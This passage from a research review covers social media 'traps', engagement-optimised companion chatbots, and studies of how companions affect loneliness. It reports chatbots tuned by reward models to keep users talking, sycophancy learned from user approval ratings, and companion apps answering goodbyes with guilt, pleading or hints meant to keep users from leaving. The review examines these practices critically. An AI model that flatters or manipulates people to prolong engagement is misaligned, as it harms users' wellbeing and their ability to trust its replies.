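An agreement to quit together might not last, either. The invented example did not specify what a student would get from using the app when nobody else did. If that were −1, nobody would want to go back after everyone had left. If it were 1, each student would be tempted to go back, and they could all end up using the app again. The real students seem closer to the second case, since TikTok users still wanted $39 to quit when others had an offer to quit too. But a break at one university would have left most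 of the world on TikTok, and a wider break might have made the app less tempting.

Companies can profit from a trap by making things worse for people who stay off their platforms. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that people without accounts cannot see comments on TikTok or full threads on X. These restrictions may have other purposes, but they put non-users at a disadvantage without improving the product for users.

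### Paying to use a platform and being paid to stop

Sunstein asked a nationally representative sample of Americans either how much they would pay to use a platform for a month or how much they would have to be paid to stop using it. Among Facebook users, the median answers were $5 to use it and $99 to stop. People often want about twice as much to give something up as they would pay to get it, but here the ratio was about 20. In an earlier pilot survey of Facebook users, 46% of those asked what they would pay said they would pay nothing.

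One explanation is that people think they are wasting their time. Someone can spend an hour a day on an app out of habit and not consider the hour worth a dollar. Sunstein also suspects that many low answers were protests against charging for something that had always been free.

The protest explanation fits the rest of the survey better. WhatsApp users would pay a median of only $10 to use it and wanted $100 to stop, though presumably few of them regard messaging their families as a waste of time. People who didn't use Facebook offered a median of $5 for it, the same as people who did, so $5 may be what people think an app ought to cost. The amounts people wanted for stopping also look unreliable, because the medians for all nine platforms were between $88 and $100. The payments were hypothetical, which made it easy to name a round number.

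A collective trap does not by itself explain the gap between what people would pay for access and what they would want to be paid to give it up. In the invented example, a student would pay up to 3 for access while the others had it, and would want 3 to give it up. The two amounts could differ if people who heard about a fee imagined the company charging everyone. They might then expect their friends to leave, which would make access worth less.

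The 2018 Facebook experiment used real payments. According to Sunstein, participants who had just spent four weeks without Facebook felt slightly better, yet they wanted a median of about $86 to stay off for another four. The median at the start was $100, but that figure covers everyone who named a price, and the researchers paid only people who had asked for less than $102. It is therefore uncertain how much the month away changed anyone's mind. Multiplying $86 by about 250 million American users suggests that Facebook is worth $21.5 billion a month to them. If Facebook is a trap, this calculation repeats the mistake of the researcher who counted a benefit of 3,000.

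Participants may have remembered their original price and adjusted it down a little, which psychologists call anchoring. Bursztyn and colleagues tested for a related kind of anchoring by choosing the first offer at random. That offer explained only 0.3% of the variation in how much TikTok users wanted to be paid to quit alone. People therefore don't seem to anchor on any number they see, but they may be more attached to a price they named themselves.

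They may also have failed to notice an improvement as small as 0.09σ, or wanted things that wellbeing scales don't measure. People who left Facebook knew less about the news, and some may have decided that hearing from their friends was worth feeling slightly more anxious. A hedonist would call that a mistake, but on Parfit's other theories it could be sensible.

A trap would explain the $86, because the participants' friends were still on Facebook, but it would not explain their mood. If the numbers in the invented example measured mood, someone who quit alone would fall from −2 to −5, whereas people who left Facebook felt a little better. So either being left out harms people in some way other than lowering their mood, or they expect it to be worse than it is. Bursztyn and colleagues accept that students may misjudge it. If people do misjudge it, some could escape by quitting alone, though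 a month away does not seem to have convinced most of the Facebook participants of this.

### What experiments on individuals can miss

When researchers pay one person to quit a platform, that person's friends stay on it. In the invented example, such an experiment would show that quitting makes a student worse off by 3. Abolishing the app would make her better off by 2, so researchers who used the experiment to predict the effect of abolition would get even its direction wrong. An experiment that finds a small benefit from quitting could likewise understate the benefit of everyone quitting.

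*Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (Felton, 2026) argues that small effects in such trials are little evidence against the claim that social media damaged teenagers' mental health. That claim is about what happened when a whole generation joined. A teenager who has never had an account may still see posts on a friend's phone, or spend her time with friends whom social media has made miserable. Her sports club may announce its matches only on Instagram. These effects reach both groups in a trial, so they disappear when researchers subtract one group's average from the other's.

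Most experiments also measure the effect of stopping for a few weeks after years of use. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) compares this to asking long-time users of the language app Duolingo to stop for a week. Their fluency would barely change, which would tell us little about how much the app had taught them.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a case in which most of an effect spread through friends. Facebook showed some American users a message that let them announce that they had voted and see how many others had. This produced about 60,000 extra votes among the users who saw the message and another 280,000 through their friends. A study of only the first group would have missed more than four-fifths of the effect.

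This shows that group effects can be much larger than individual ones, but not that this is true of social media's effects on wellbeing. Felton does not claim that it is, and does not fully endorse the view that social media caused the decline in teenagers' mental health. Bak-Coleman and colleagues add that interactions between people can also weaken or reverse an effect. If a whole class left Instagram, the students might see more of each other, or they might all move to another app. The argument about group effects could also be used to explain away small results for almost any popular product suspected of harm, so anyone who thinks the group effect is large still needs evidence of it.

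Felton recommends experiments that randomly assign whole groups. For example, researchers could ask all the pupils at some schools to give up social media and compare them with pupils at other schools. This would capture effects that pass between classmates, but not those from friends elsewhere or the wider culture.

### Early results from Australia's account ban

Australia's new age limit was meant to remove a whole age group from social media at once. It requires platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts, but it does not penalise children who keep them.

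Most children who had accounts seem to have kept them at first. *Early days, early insights* (2026), a report by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, covers 803 children aged 10 to 15 who answered surveys shortly before the ban and about three months after it began. The share with an account on at least one restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, a net drop of about a fifth. The share who had used one in the past four weeks fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%, since children can watch many videos without an account or use someone else's. Half of those who still had accounts said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age.

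Unsurprisingly, then, most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing or offline activities. They used messaging apps and played online games more often than before. The share of parents who were unaware of their child's recent social media use rose from 23.3% to 33.3%.

Children's beliefs about their peers changed more than their own use did. The share who thought that most children their age use social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and the share who thought that those without it were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. These beliefs matter because the trap depends on how bad it is to stay off. In the invented example, if the value of staying off rose from −5 to −1, students would prefer it to using the app at −2, and they could start leaving without being paid. The drop of seven percentage points in the belief that non-users miss out is far short of such a change. Some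 children may also have given the answer they thought the adults wanted, and eSafety had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the law caused the changes.

*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) followed 408 adolescents and compared those just under 16 with those just over. More than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms after three months. Daily social media use fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 and 15, while it rose from 80% to 89% among the over-16s. These trends are consistent with an effect of the law, but the researchers found no clear jump in use at the age limit. They had designed the study to detect a difference of 45 percentage points there, so it could easily have missed a moderate one.

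Even a larger study of this kind could miss the effects of removing platforms from a whole group at once, because fifteen-year-olds and sixteen-year-olds share classrooms and friends. If the ban led a whole school to spend its lunch breaks talking, pupils on both sides of the age limit would benefit, and comparing them would not reveal that benefit.

Later surveys may be more informative if platforms start to enforce the limit. Barnes and colleagues planned to question their participants again in December 2026. *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that will follow adolescents' mental health over four rounds. eSafety intends to compare children who keep their accounts with children who lose them, but this would again compare individuals, many of whom know each other. Researchers could learn more about the trap by comparing schools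 where most pupils lost their accounts with similar schools where few did.

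## How companion systems attract and keep users

Few people use a chatbot companion because their classmates do, so a company can't count on users' friends to keep them on its app. It has to rely on users' conversations with the chatbot, and it controls the chatbot's side of them.

### Choosing replies that keep people talking

A language model can write many replies to the same message. To tune a chatbot for engagement, a company trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict how users will react to each reply. The company can use these predictions to choose among several replies during a conversation, or to train the chatbot to write replies with better predicted reactions.

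Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe an early case at Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. They started with a fairly small language model, GPT-J, and trained it further on novels, because ordinary dialogue had made it dull. They then trained a reward model on past conversations from the app. In the simplest version,

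score = probability that the user sends another message after this reply.

The chatbot drafts four replies to each message, a reward model estimates how likely the user is to answer each one, and the user sees the draft with the highest score. Suppose someone writes that her boss shouted at her. One draft offers sympathy and suggests an early night, and it scores 0.60. Another asks what the boss said and scores highest, at 0.85. She sees the question, even if an early night would have done her more good.

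Users sent 51% more messages per conversation when a chatbot used a reward model, trained on 12 million replies, to choose among draft replies. Choosing among 16 drafts instead of four added about 14%, but writing the drafts took four times as much computation. An artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3%.

The researchers also ran a 30-day test in which separate groups of new users got either no reward model or one of three versions. Users can press a button in the app to get a different reply, and two of the versions used each press as a sign that the first reply was bad.

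| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These changes are relative, so if 10 users in 100 would otherwise have been active on day 30, the third version would have raised that to about 13. The version that lengthened conversations most did least to bring people back, and the gap is well outside the margins of error of about 4.5 points. This fits the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which longer sessions can be worse.

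Chai Research treats day-30 retention as its main metric and uses conversation length as a substitute that is easier to measure. The 30-day test shows that conversation length can be a misleading guide to retention. Retention is no more reliable a sign of benefit to users with companion systems than with feeds.

Most companies have published little about their methods, but Meta has described its own in some detail. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive models for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators picked the more engaging reply from each pair. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and the team trained the chatbot to score well on it. The team also used models that predicted whether a user would answer within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up to help select training examples.

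After publicly launching its AI characters in July 2024, Meta tested each of eight new models on randomly chosen users for a week. Seven increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much the active users used them.

The reward model scored the eighth model's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on prompts from real users, but active users used the eighth model 2.9% less. Training had raised the chatbot's scores partly through changes that people didn't care for, including many more emojis. Meta's team now treats a rate above 65% on this comparison as a warning.

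Some of the extra engagement probably came from improvements to the characters. Over the first eight versions, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, and people who design a character presumably want it to follow their instructions. But a week of usage data can't distinguish users who were enjoying a better character from users who were finding it harder to stop.

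### How approval leads to flattery

A chatbot can learn to flatter users even if its developer never asks for flattery or tries to prolong conversations. Developers often train models on ratings, and people tend to rate a reply more highly when it agrees with them. Suppose many users ask about plans to leave a job and open a café. Replies that point out a problem with the budget get a thumbs-up from 6% of users, and replies that call the plan brave get one from 12%. Training on those ratings makes the second kind of reply more common.

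On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, and three days later it began to withdraw it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had gone beyond compliments to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward signal.

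Some testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI went ahead because users had rated it well in tests. Those user tests could hardly have caught the problem, because they relied on the same kind of momentary approval that had caused it.

Nie and colleagues at Meta had a similar problem. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up learned to score pleasantries highly. They therefore decided against training the chatbot directly on these predictions.

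Making a chatbot friendlier can also make it more sycophantic. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted a model from very cold to very warm, its average score on tests of sycophancy rose from 37% to 89%. A company that only means to make its assistant pleasant may therefore get one that agrees with people too readily.

### Character, memory and availability

Companion apps also give people reasons to return, such as the persona, or character, that the chatbot plays. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) identified ten common roles in posts from seven Reddit communities, including soulmate, philosopher and coach, and looked for signs of behavioural addiction in what people wrote about each. Accounts of chatbots as romantic partners often described using the chatbot to change one's mood (38%) or a growing attachment to it (15%). Accounts of chatbots as coaches were more likely to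 describe disruption to daily life or offline relationships (25%).

The result for coaches is surprising because a coach sounds like the more sensible companion, but people whose lives are already in disorder may be more likely to want a coach. The researchers inferred these signs from what people chose to post, so the percentages are not a reliable measure of how common such problems are among users.

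A chatbot's memory of earlier conversations seems to matter less than one might expect. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, giving the chatbot a summary of those conversations made people see it as slightly more like a friend (3 points on a 100-point scale), but had no detectable effect on how engaging or likeable they found it. Warmth alone may create an impression of memory. Among people whose chatbot remembered nothing, those with a warmer model were more likely to think it remembered earlier conversations.

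A companion is also available at any hour. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) lists this among several features that make attachment likely, along with empathy, validation and an apparent lack of judgement. Human friends may be empathetic, but they are not always available or patient. Among 14 interviewed users of the companion app Replika, some kept the app open while they worked and others used it at lunch or before bed.

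Some apps send unprompted messages to users who have been away. Similarly, in conversations with Meta's characters, the model sometimes sends a picture that the user didn't request. The version that introduced these pictures raised the regularity of use by 2.1%, though it also included other improvements.

### What happens when a user says goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot as they would to a person, so the software can detect that they are about to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations across three datasets, and in more than half among some of the longest conversations.

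In one study, GPT-4o played a user on six popular companion apps. It said goodbye after four exchanges, and researchers classified the app's reply. They did this 200 times per app. The share of replies that used emotional manipulation was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across these five apps. It was zero on Flourish, an app designed for wellbeing. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included pleading, hinting at something still to come, and describing the character physically holding the user back.

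De Freitas and colleagues attribute the contrast with Flourish to each app's purpose. That is plausible, but the audit can't show that any company intended these replies. On three of the apps, the researchers spoke to popular characters, and a character written as a possessive boyfriend would naturally object to a goodbye. Chai, which openly tunes its chatbots for retention, had the lowest rate of these replies among the five.

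To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk with a chatbot for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive a randomly chosen reply. Participants could then leave immediately or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies and said how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the farewell | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
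|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Every tactic prolonged the conversation. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, makes the effect sound larger than it was because people who got a neutral reply sent almost nothing afterwards. The most effective tactic kept people for an extra 82 seconds. Among 250 people who sent at least one more message after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it.

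Hinting that there was more to say worked by making people curious, while the pushier replies worked partly by making them angry enough to answer back. None of the tactics worked by making the conversation more enjoyable. People rated the hint as more manipulative than a neutral reply, but it was the only tactic that did not significantly increase their intention to quit the app or criticise it to others, or their belief that its maker should be legally liable. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to prefer it.

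De Freitas suggests that pleading works because people feel responsible for a chatbot that seems distressed, as they would for a pet. The experiments give this idea little support so far, since pleading had the smallest effect of the five tactics and guilt did not explain any of the effects. People may need to know a companion for longer than 15 minutes before they feel guilty about leaving it.

### Wanting a companion more and liking it less

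Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it. The two usually go together, but people can want something without liking it, as when a gambler keeps playing a machine she no longer enjoys. In a further experiment on farewells after a 15-minute chat, the hint increased wanting but not expected liking. It raised people's curiosity about what the chatbot would say from about 52 to 68 points out of 100, while their expected enjoyment of continuing stayed at about 57.

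Kirk and colleagues tested whether wanting and liking diverge over weeks. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a pattern in those numbers that made a model's replies more relationship-seeking, and they added some multiple of it, λ, as the model worked:

adjusted numbers = usual numbers + λ × relationship-seeking pattern.

At λ = 1 the chatbot was warm and humorous, talked about its feelings and claimed to have had experiences. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal. Researchers can also change a chatbot's manner with written instructions, but users can often undo those by asking it to behave differently. Changes made by varying λ were much harder to override.

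The researchers enrolled 2,028 UK adults in the four-week trial in spring 2025. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five values of λ between −1 and 1, to emotional or political topics, and to a chatbot with or without memory. Participants talked with the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday, and 1,820 completed the final session.

After the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking models (λ above zero) 11 points higher for engagement, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below zero). By the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points. About half of the change came from falling ratings for the relationship-seeking models and half from rising ratings for the relationship-avoiding ones. Participants rated the two kinds equally helpful throughout. On this trend, the engagement gap would still have been more than 9 points after five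 conversations, so a company that tested a relationship-seeking model for a week would have overestimated its lasting appeal.

Signs of wanting showed the opposite pattern. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. This separation distress averaged 6 points higher with relationship-seeking models and grew faster. People who had used these models also became more interested in having an AI companion in future, by about 6 points relative to the others. Meanwhile, participants' sense that the chatbot understood them declined, and did so fastest with the warmest models.

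Distress rose mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot for good, so the rise may reflect the end of the study more than a steadily growing bond. At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend some of their own time saying goodbye to the chatbot. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as in a separate study with only one session per person, but on average the warm models did not prompt more goodbyes than the cold ones.

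Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that one additional person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 if the conversations were also emotional instead of political. They call the pattern a signal of dependency, which is a strong word for small changes in ratings, some of which must be due to chance.

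The trial detected no benefit to mental or social health. Conversations with warmer models improved people's mood slightly more at the time, but this difference shrank over the month. Afterwards, the difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models was 0.00σ for emotional health (confidence interval −0.05σ to 0.05σ) and 0.04σ for social health (−0.02σ to 0.10σ). This makes a large benefit from warmth unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from both kinds of model, because everyone in the trial talked to an AI. People assigned to emotional topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06σ) than those assigned to politics.

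A moderate dose (λ = 0.5) had the strongest effects. People found the warmest model less appealing and grew less attached to it, perhaps because its displays of feeling seemed excessive for a machine. The researchers also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that models were becoming more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model corresponded to a λ of about 0.28, so ordinary assistants were not far from the level that produced the most attachment.

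Assigned daily chats are an imperfect guide to how people use companions. Increased use is the clearest sign that people want a companion, but the trial could not measure this because the researchers set the schedule and paid participants to follow it. Most participants also had not sought out a companion. A lonely person who designs her own might become attached much faster or benefit more.

In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 110 people who already had AI companions to talk to a plain chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first participants rated it quite differently from their own companions, but by the third week the two sets of ratings had begun to converge. An assigned chatbot can apparently stand in for a chosen companion in some respects, at least for people who are used to having one.

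### When a companion changes or disappears

A company can alter a companion overnight or shut it down. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan et al., 2026) documents 30 such events on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. In one, OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, and users who considered the model a friend protested. When the Soulmate app closed, many of the 58 users in an earlier study described the loss as a kind of death, and many tried to recreate their companion elsewhere.

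Do and colleagues compared the language of Reddit posts from before and after each event. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts increased immediately. Several kinds of distress rose more when the change removed features that had sustained the relationship, or when the company gave users little help with the transition.

These results probably overstate how much a typical change upsets people. Except when a companion disappeared completely, the study included an event only if there was already evidence that users had reacted badly. Forums also attract new posters after bad news, so the average distress in posts can rise even if no individual becomes more distressed.

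Other evidence suggests that many regular users are really attached to their companions. De Freitas describes a survey in which Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, though less than a pet. They also felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a close family member. But grief is weak evidence that a relationship was good for someone, since people also grieve for relationships that made them miserable.

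### Limits, targets and laws

Some developers have begun to interrupt long conversations. OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025. There is little direct evidence on whether such reminders help. The sleep reminders on a Chinese video app increased late-night use, but probably because of what the recommender learned from them. That may not happen with a chatbot. In the 2020 experiment on digital addiction, limits that people set for themselves reduced social media use, so users might do better with a limit they choose in advance than with a suggestion in the middle of a conversation.

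A simpler measure would be for companions to let users say goodbye without manipulating them into staying. This is evidently possible, since Flourish never used manipulation in the farewell audit. Regulators could also check for manipulation cheaply by repeating the audit.

After the suicide of a 14-year-old user and pressure from regulators, Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat by late November. Do and colleagues note that some users found the loss of access very distressing. The distress to teenagers who already had a companion has to be weighed against the protection of those who would otherwise have started. Companies may reduce this distress by giving notice. In an experiment that Do and colleagues cite, people who knew in advance that an AI interaction would end felt less loss than people who did not, and the difference was larger among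 those who were more attached.

Developers' stated targets differ widely. Chai Research's *AI Post Training* refers to "optimizing for user retention", and Meta's team defined its goal as increasing engagement. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says ChatGPT's goal is to help people explore ideas and make decisions. But OpenAI published that statement while it was withdrawing a model that flattered people, so a better target is not enough. The reward signals and release tests also have to fit the target, for instance by including ratings from people who have used a new model for a month.

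New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require operators to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires operators to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California requires similar reminders, along with a suggestion to take a break, for users the operator knows are minors.

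The average session on a dedicated companion platform lasts only a few minutes, so a three-hour reminder will appear in very few conversations. The people who see it are among the heaviest users, who may need it most, but someone who talks to a companion for ten minutes at a time, 15 times a day, may never see it. Neither law stops a company from choosing each reply based on how likely the user is to answer it.

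## What companions do to loneliness and time with other people

Researchers have reported both decreases and increases in loneliness among people who talk to an AI companion many times a day. Their results differ partly because they measured loneliness at different times, from a minute after a conversation to a year later, and compared companions with different alternatives, such as sitting alone or texting another person.

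### Relief after a conversation

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports the most favourable results. In one experiment, the researchers randomly assigned online workers to spend 15 minutes texting a chatbot, texting a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Another group texted a chatbot that claimed to be a person, and the researchers analysed only the 37% who believed it. Participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and afterwards.

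| How they spent 15 minutes | People | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texting a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Texting a chatbot they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Texting a stranger | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The chatbot reduced loneliness by almost 12 points (6.8 + 4.9) compared with doing nothing, and worked about as well as texting a stranger. "Doing nothing" meant sitting without a device, a person or a pet, which few people would choose when lonely. YouTube is a more realistic alternative, and the chatbot's advantage over it was less than 4 points. Loneliness also fell among YouTube viewers, and that fall narrowly missed statistical significance. With groups this small, the experiment is weak evidence that a chatbot works better than videos.

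The chatbot's manner seems to matter. In a larger experiment with 1,381 people, De Freitas and colleagues gave the same language model three sets of instructions. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points among people who talked with a caring companion and by 2.1 among those who used a businesslike assistant. It did not change significantly among those whose chatbot would help only with grammar, arithmetic and converting units. Participants also rated how heard they felt, giving the companion an average of 71 out of 100 and the assistant 25. This difference accounted for much of the companion's advantage.

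De Freitas and colleagues ran another experiment in which 713 people answered the loneliness questions only after chatting, because asking beforehand might prompt people to report an improvement. Loneliness averaged 25.6 among those who had talked with the companion and 36.9 among those who had talked with the limited chatbot, so the companion does appear to relieve loneliness.

The relief doesn't seem to last, however. In a week-long experiment, 314 people completed a 15-minute conversation with a chatbot every day. Their loneliness was about 6 points lower after each conversation than before it, on average, with the largest fall on the first day. But a control group who only answered a daily questionnaire became less lonely over the week at least as quickly as the chatbot users. On average, the chatbot users seem to have started each conversation about as lonely as the control group, which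 suggests that the relief had gone by the next day. The published version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), describes the effects as "momentary reductions".

### Trials of two to six weeks

*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) tested whether daily conversations have a lasting benefit. Li's team randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting a chatbot called Sam, texting another first-year student they didn't know, or writing a one-sentence journal entry. The team designed Sam to behave like an ideal supportive friend who listens, validates feelings and checks in.

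According to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, only the students who texted another student were less lonely on day 15 than at the start. Students who texted the chatbot, Sam, did no better than those who kept a journal. With roughly 100 students in each group, the trial could have missed a small benefit from the chatbot, but probably not a large one.

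Students did report less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal. As Li told 404 Media, people feel better if you ask them straight after a conversation with an AI. When people were surveyed could explain most of the apparent conflict with De Freitas and colleagues. Suppose each chat lowers loneliness by 6 points for two hours. A survey taken just after each chat would show a 6-point benefit every day, however long the study lasted, but one taken the next morning would show none.

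Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, so a lack of warmth doesn't explain the result. Students were more likely to return empathy to a person than to Sam, and Li suggests that people feel less lonely when they can give support as well as receive it. But a fellow student differs from a chatbot in other ways too. The pair might meet on campus or sit together in a lecture, and after a fortnight each knows somebody new. The students who texted a person were also the most likely to keep up the habit after the trial ended.

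The best-known trial, by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI, lasted four weeks. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 people to a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or open-ended conversation. Neither assignment had a significant effect on loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. An earlier version of the paper had reported some differences by voice and topic.

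This trial suggests that voice and topic make little difference on average. It doesn't show how people would have fared without a chatbot, because everyone in it used one, as in the trial of relationship-seeking models by Kirk and colleagues.

Fang and colleagues also found that people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they had. The researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, so this is only a correlation. For example, a participant whose partner moved out in the second week might well have talked to the chatbot more and been lonelier by the fourth week.

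A longer trial found a small benefit from Flourish, an app that encourages people to contact one another. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges and universities to use the app for six weeks or join a waiting list. Its chatbot asks how the user is feeling, talks for a while and then suggests an activity, such as paying someone a compliment or going for a walk. The researchers asked students in the app group to use it at least twice a week, and they used it about three and a half days a week on average.

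Both groups became less lonely during the term, and the students with the app did so slightly faster. The standardised effect on the trend in loneliness was only 0.03, and the effect on their sense of belonging was similar. The loneliness result isn't very secure, because Cachia and colleagues measured about a dozen outcomes and this result would have occurred by chance about 4% of the time. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly.

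A waiting list is also a weak comparison, because students who get a new app may expect to feel better, or feel that somebody is looking after them, whatever the app contains. Two of the researchers work for Flourish's maker, and a third, De Freitas, advises the company and owns shares in it. De Freitas also led the audit of farewells in which Flourish was the only app that never tried to manipulate users into staying. Both results may be right, but independent researchers should try to replicate them.

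### A year of use

Trials of a few weeks can't show how a companion affects people over a year. The only evidence we have on that comes from surveys of people who chose how much to use one. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* reports that they surveyed people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times.

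Repeated surveys let researchers check which change came first. If people use chatbots more in spring and are lonelier by summer, their summer loneliness can't have caused the extra use in spring. Folk and Dunn found this pattern when they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, they found that people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but heavier chatbot use did not predict a significant drop in connection.

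Neither measure is clearly the right one. A single question about isolation may detect changes that a stable scale misses, but it is also more sensitive to how someone feels that day. Folk and Dunn had not chosen these analyses in advance, and they urge caution. The Star nevertheless headlined its report on the research, *Lonely?* (2026), with the claim that talking to a chatbot "will just make you lonelier".

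Something else could also cause both changes. A man who falls out with his closest friend in March may turn to a chatbot in April and feel isolated in July, even if the chatbot has no effect on him. Folk and Dunn tracked major events such as breakups and house moves to guard against this, but people often drift apart without any event that a survey would record.

In the first Character.AI survey by Zhang and colleagues, users who mainly wanted companionship had lower wellbeing, by roughly half a standard deviation. The gap was wider among people who used the chatbots intensively or confided in them a lot. However, people who used the chatbots more intensively for any purpose tended to have higher wellbeing. The measure of intensity includes questions about whether users are proud to tell people about their chatbots and would be sorry to lose them, so it partly measures whether they like using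 them.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports two surveys of users, taken about a year apart. Of the 1,182 people who answered the first survey, 439 answered the second, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. People who used chatbots heavily at the first survey tended to still use them heavily at the second, and the heavier users at the second survey had lower wellbeing than their earlier answers would predict. After the researchers accounted for later use, use at the first survey had no direct link with wellbeing a year later.

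The second survey also asked how much time people had spent with others in person over the past week. Heavier chatbot users had spent less, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. To estimate how far time with others explained the link between chatbots and wellbeing, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the two associations:

link through time with others = −0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02.

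The −0.17 means that people whose use was one standard deviation higher spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. After accounting for that time, the remaining link between use and wellbeing was −0.06. On these figures, time with others explains less than a third of the association between sustained use and lower wellbeing, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that it is the main explanation. The remaining −0.06 was not statistically significant, but that may only mean that 439 people were too few to measure it precisely.

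It is also unclear what caused what. Zhang and colleagues did not ask at the start how much time users spent with people in person, so they can't tell whether heavy users had cut down on seeing people or had never seen many. They measured chatbot use, time in person and wellbeing at the second survey, and any of the three could have affected the others. The question about time in person also counted colleagues and classmates, so a user who lost her job would have reported less contact and probably lower wellbeing, and she would have had more free time for Character.AI.

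Dropout makes the results harder to interpret. Most of the people who dropped out had left Prolific, the website through which the researchers recruited, but heavy users and people with higher wellbeing were also less likely to return. If many heavy users with high wellbeing dropped out, the remaining sample could show a negative link between use and wellbeing that was weaker or absent among all users. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for dropout, but they could account only for differences they had measured or were willing to make assumptions about.

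### Displacement, loneliness or a loop

The link between companion use and loneliness has three obvious explanations. Companions may displace contact with people, lonely people may seek out companions, or companion use and loneliness may reinforce each other.

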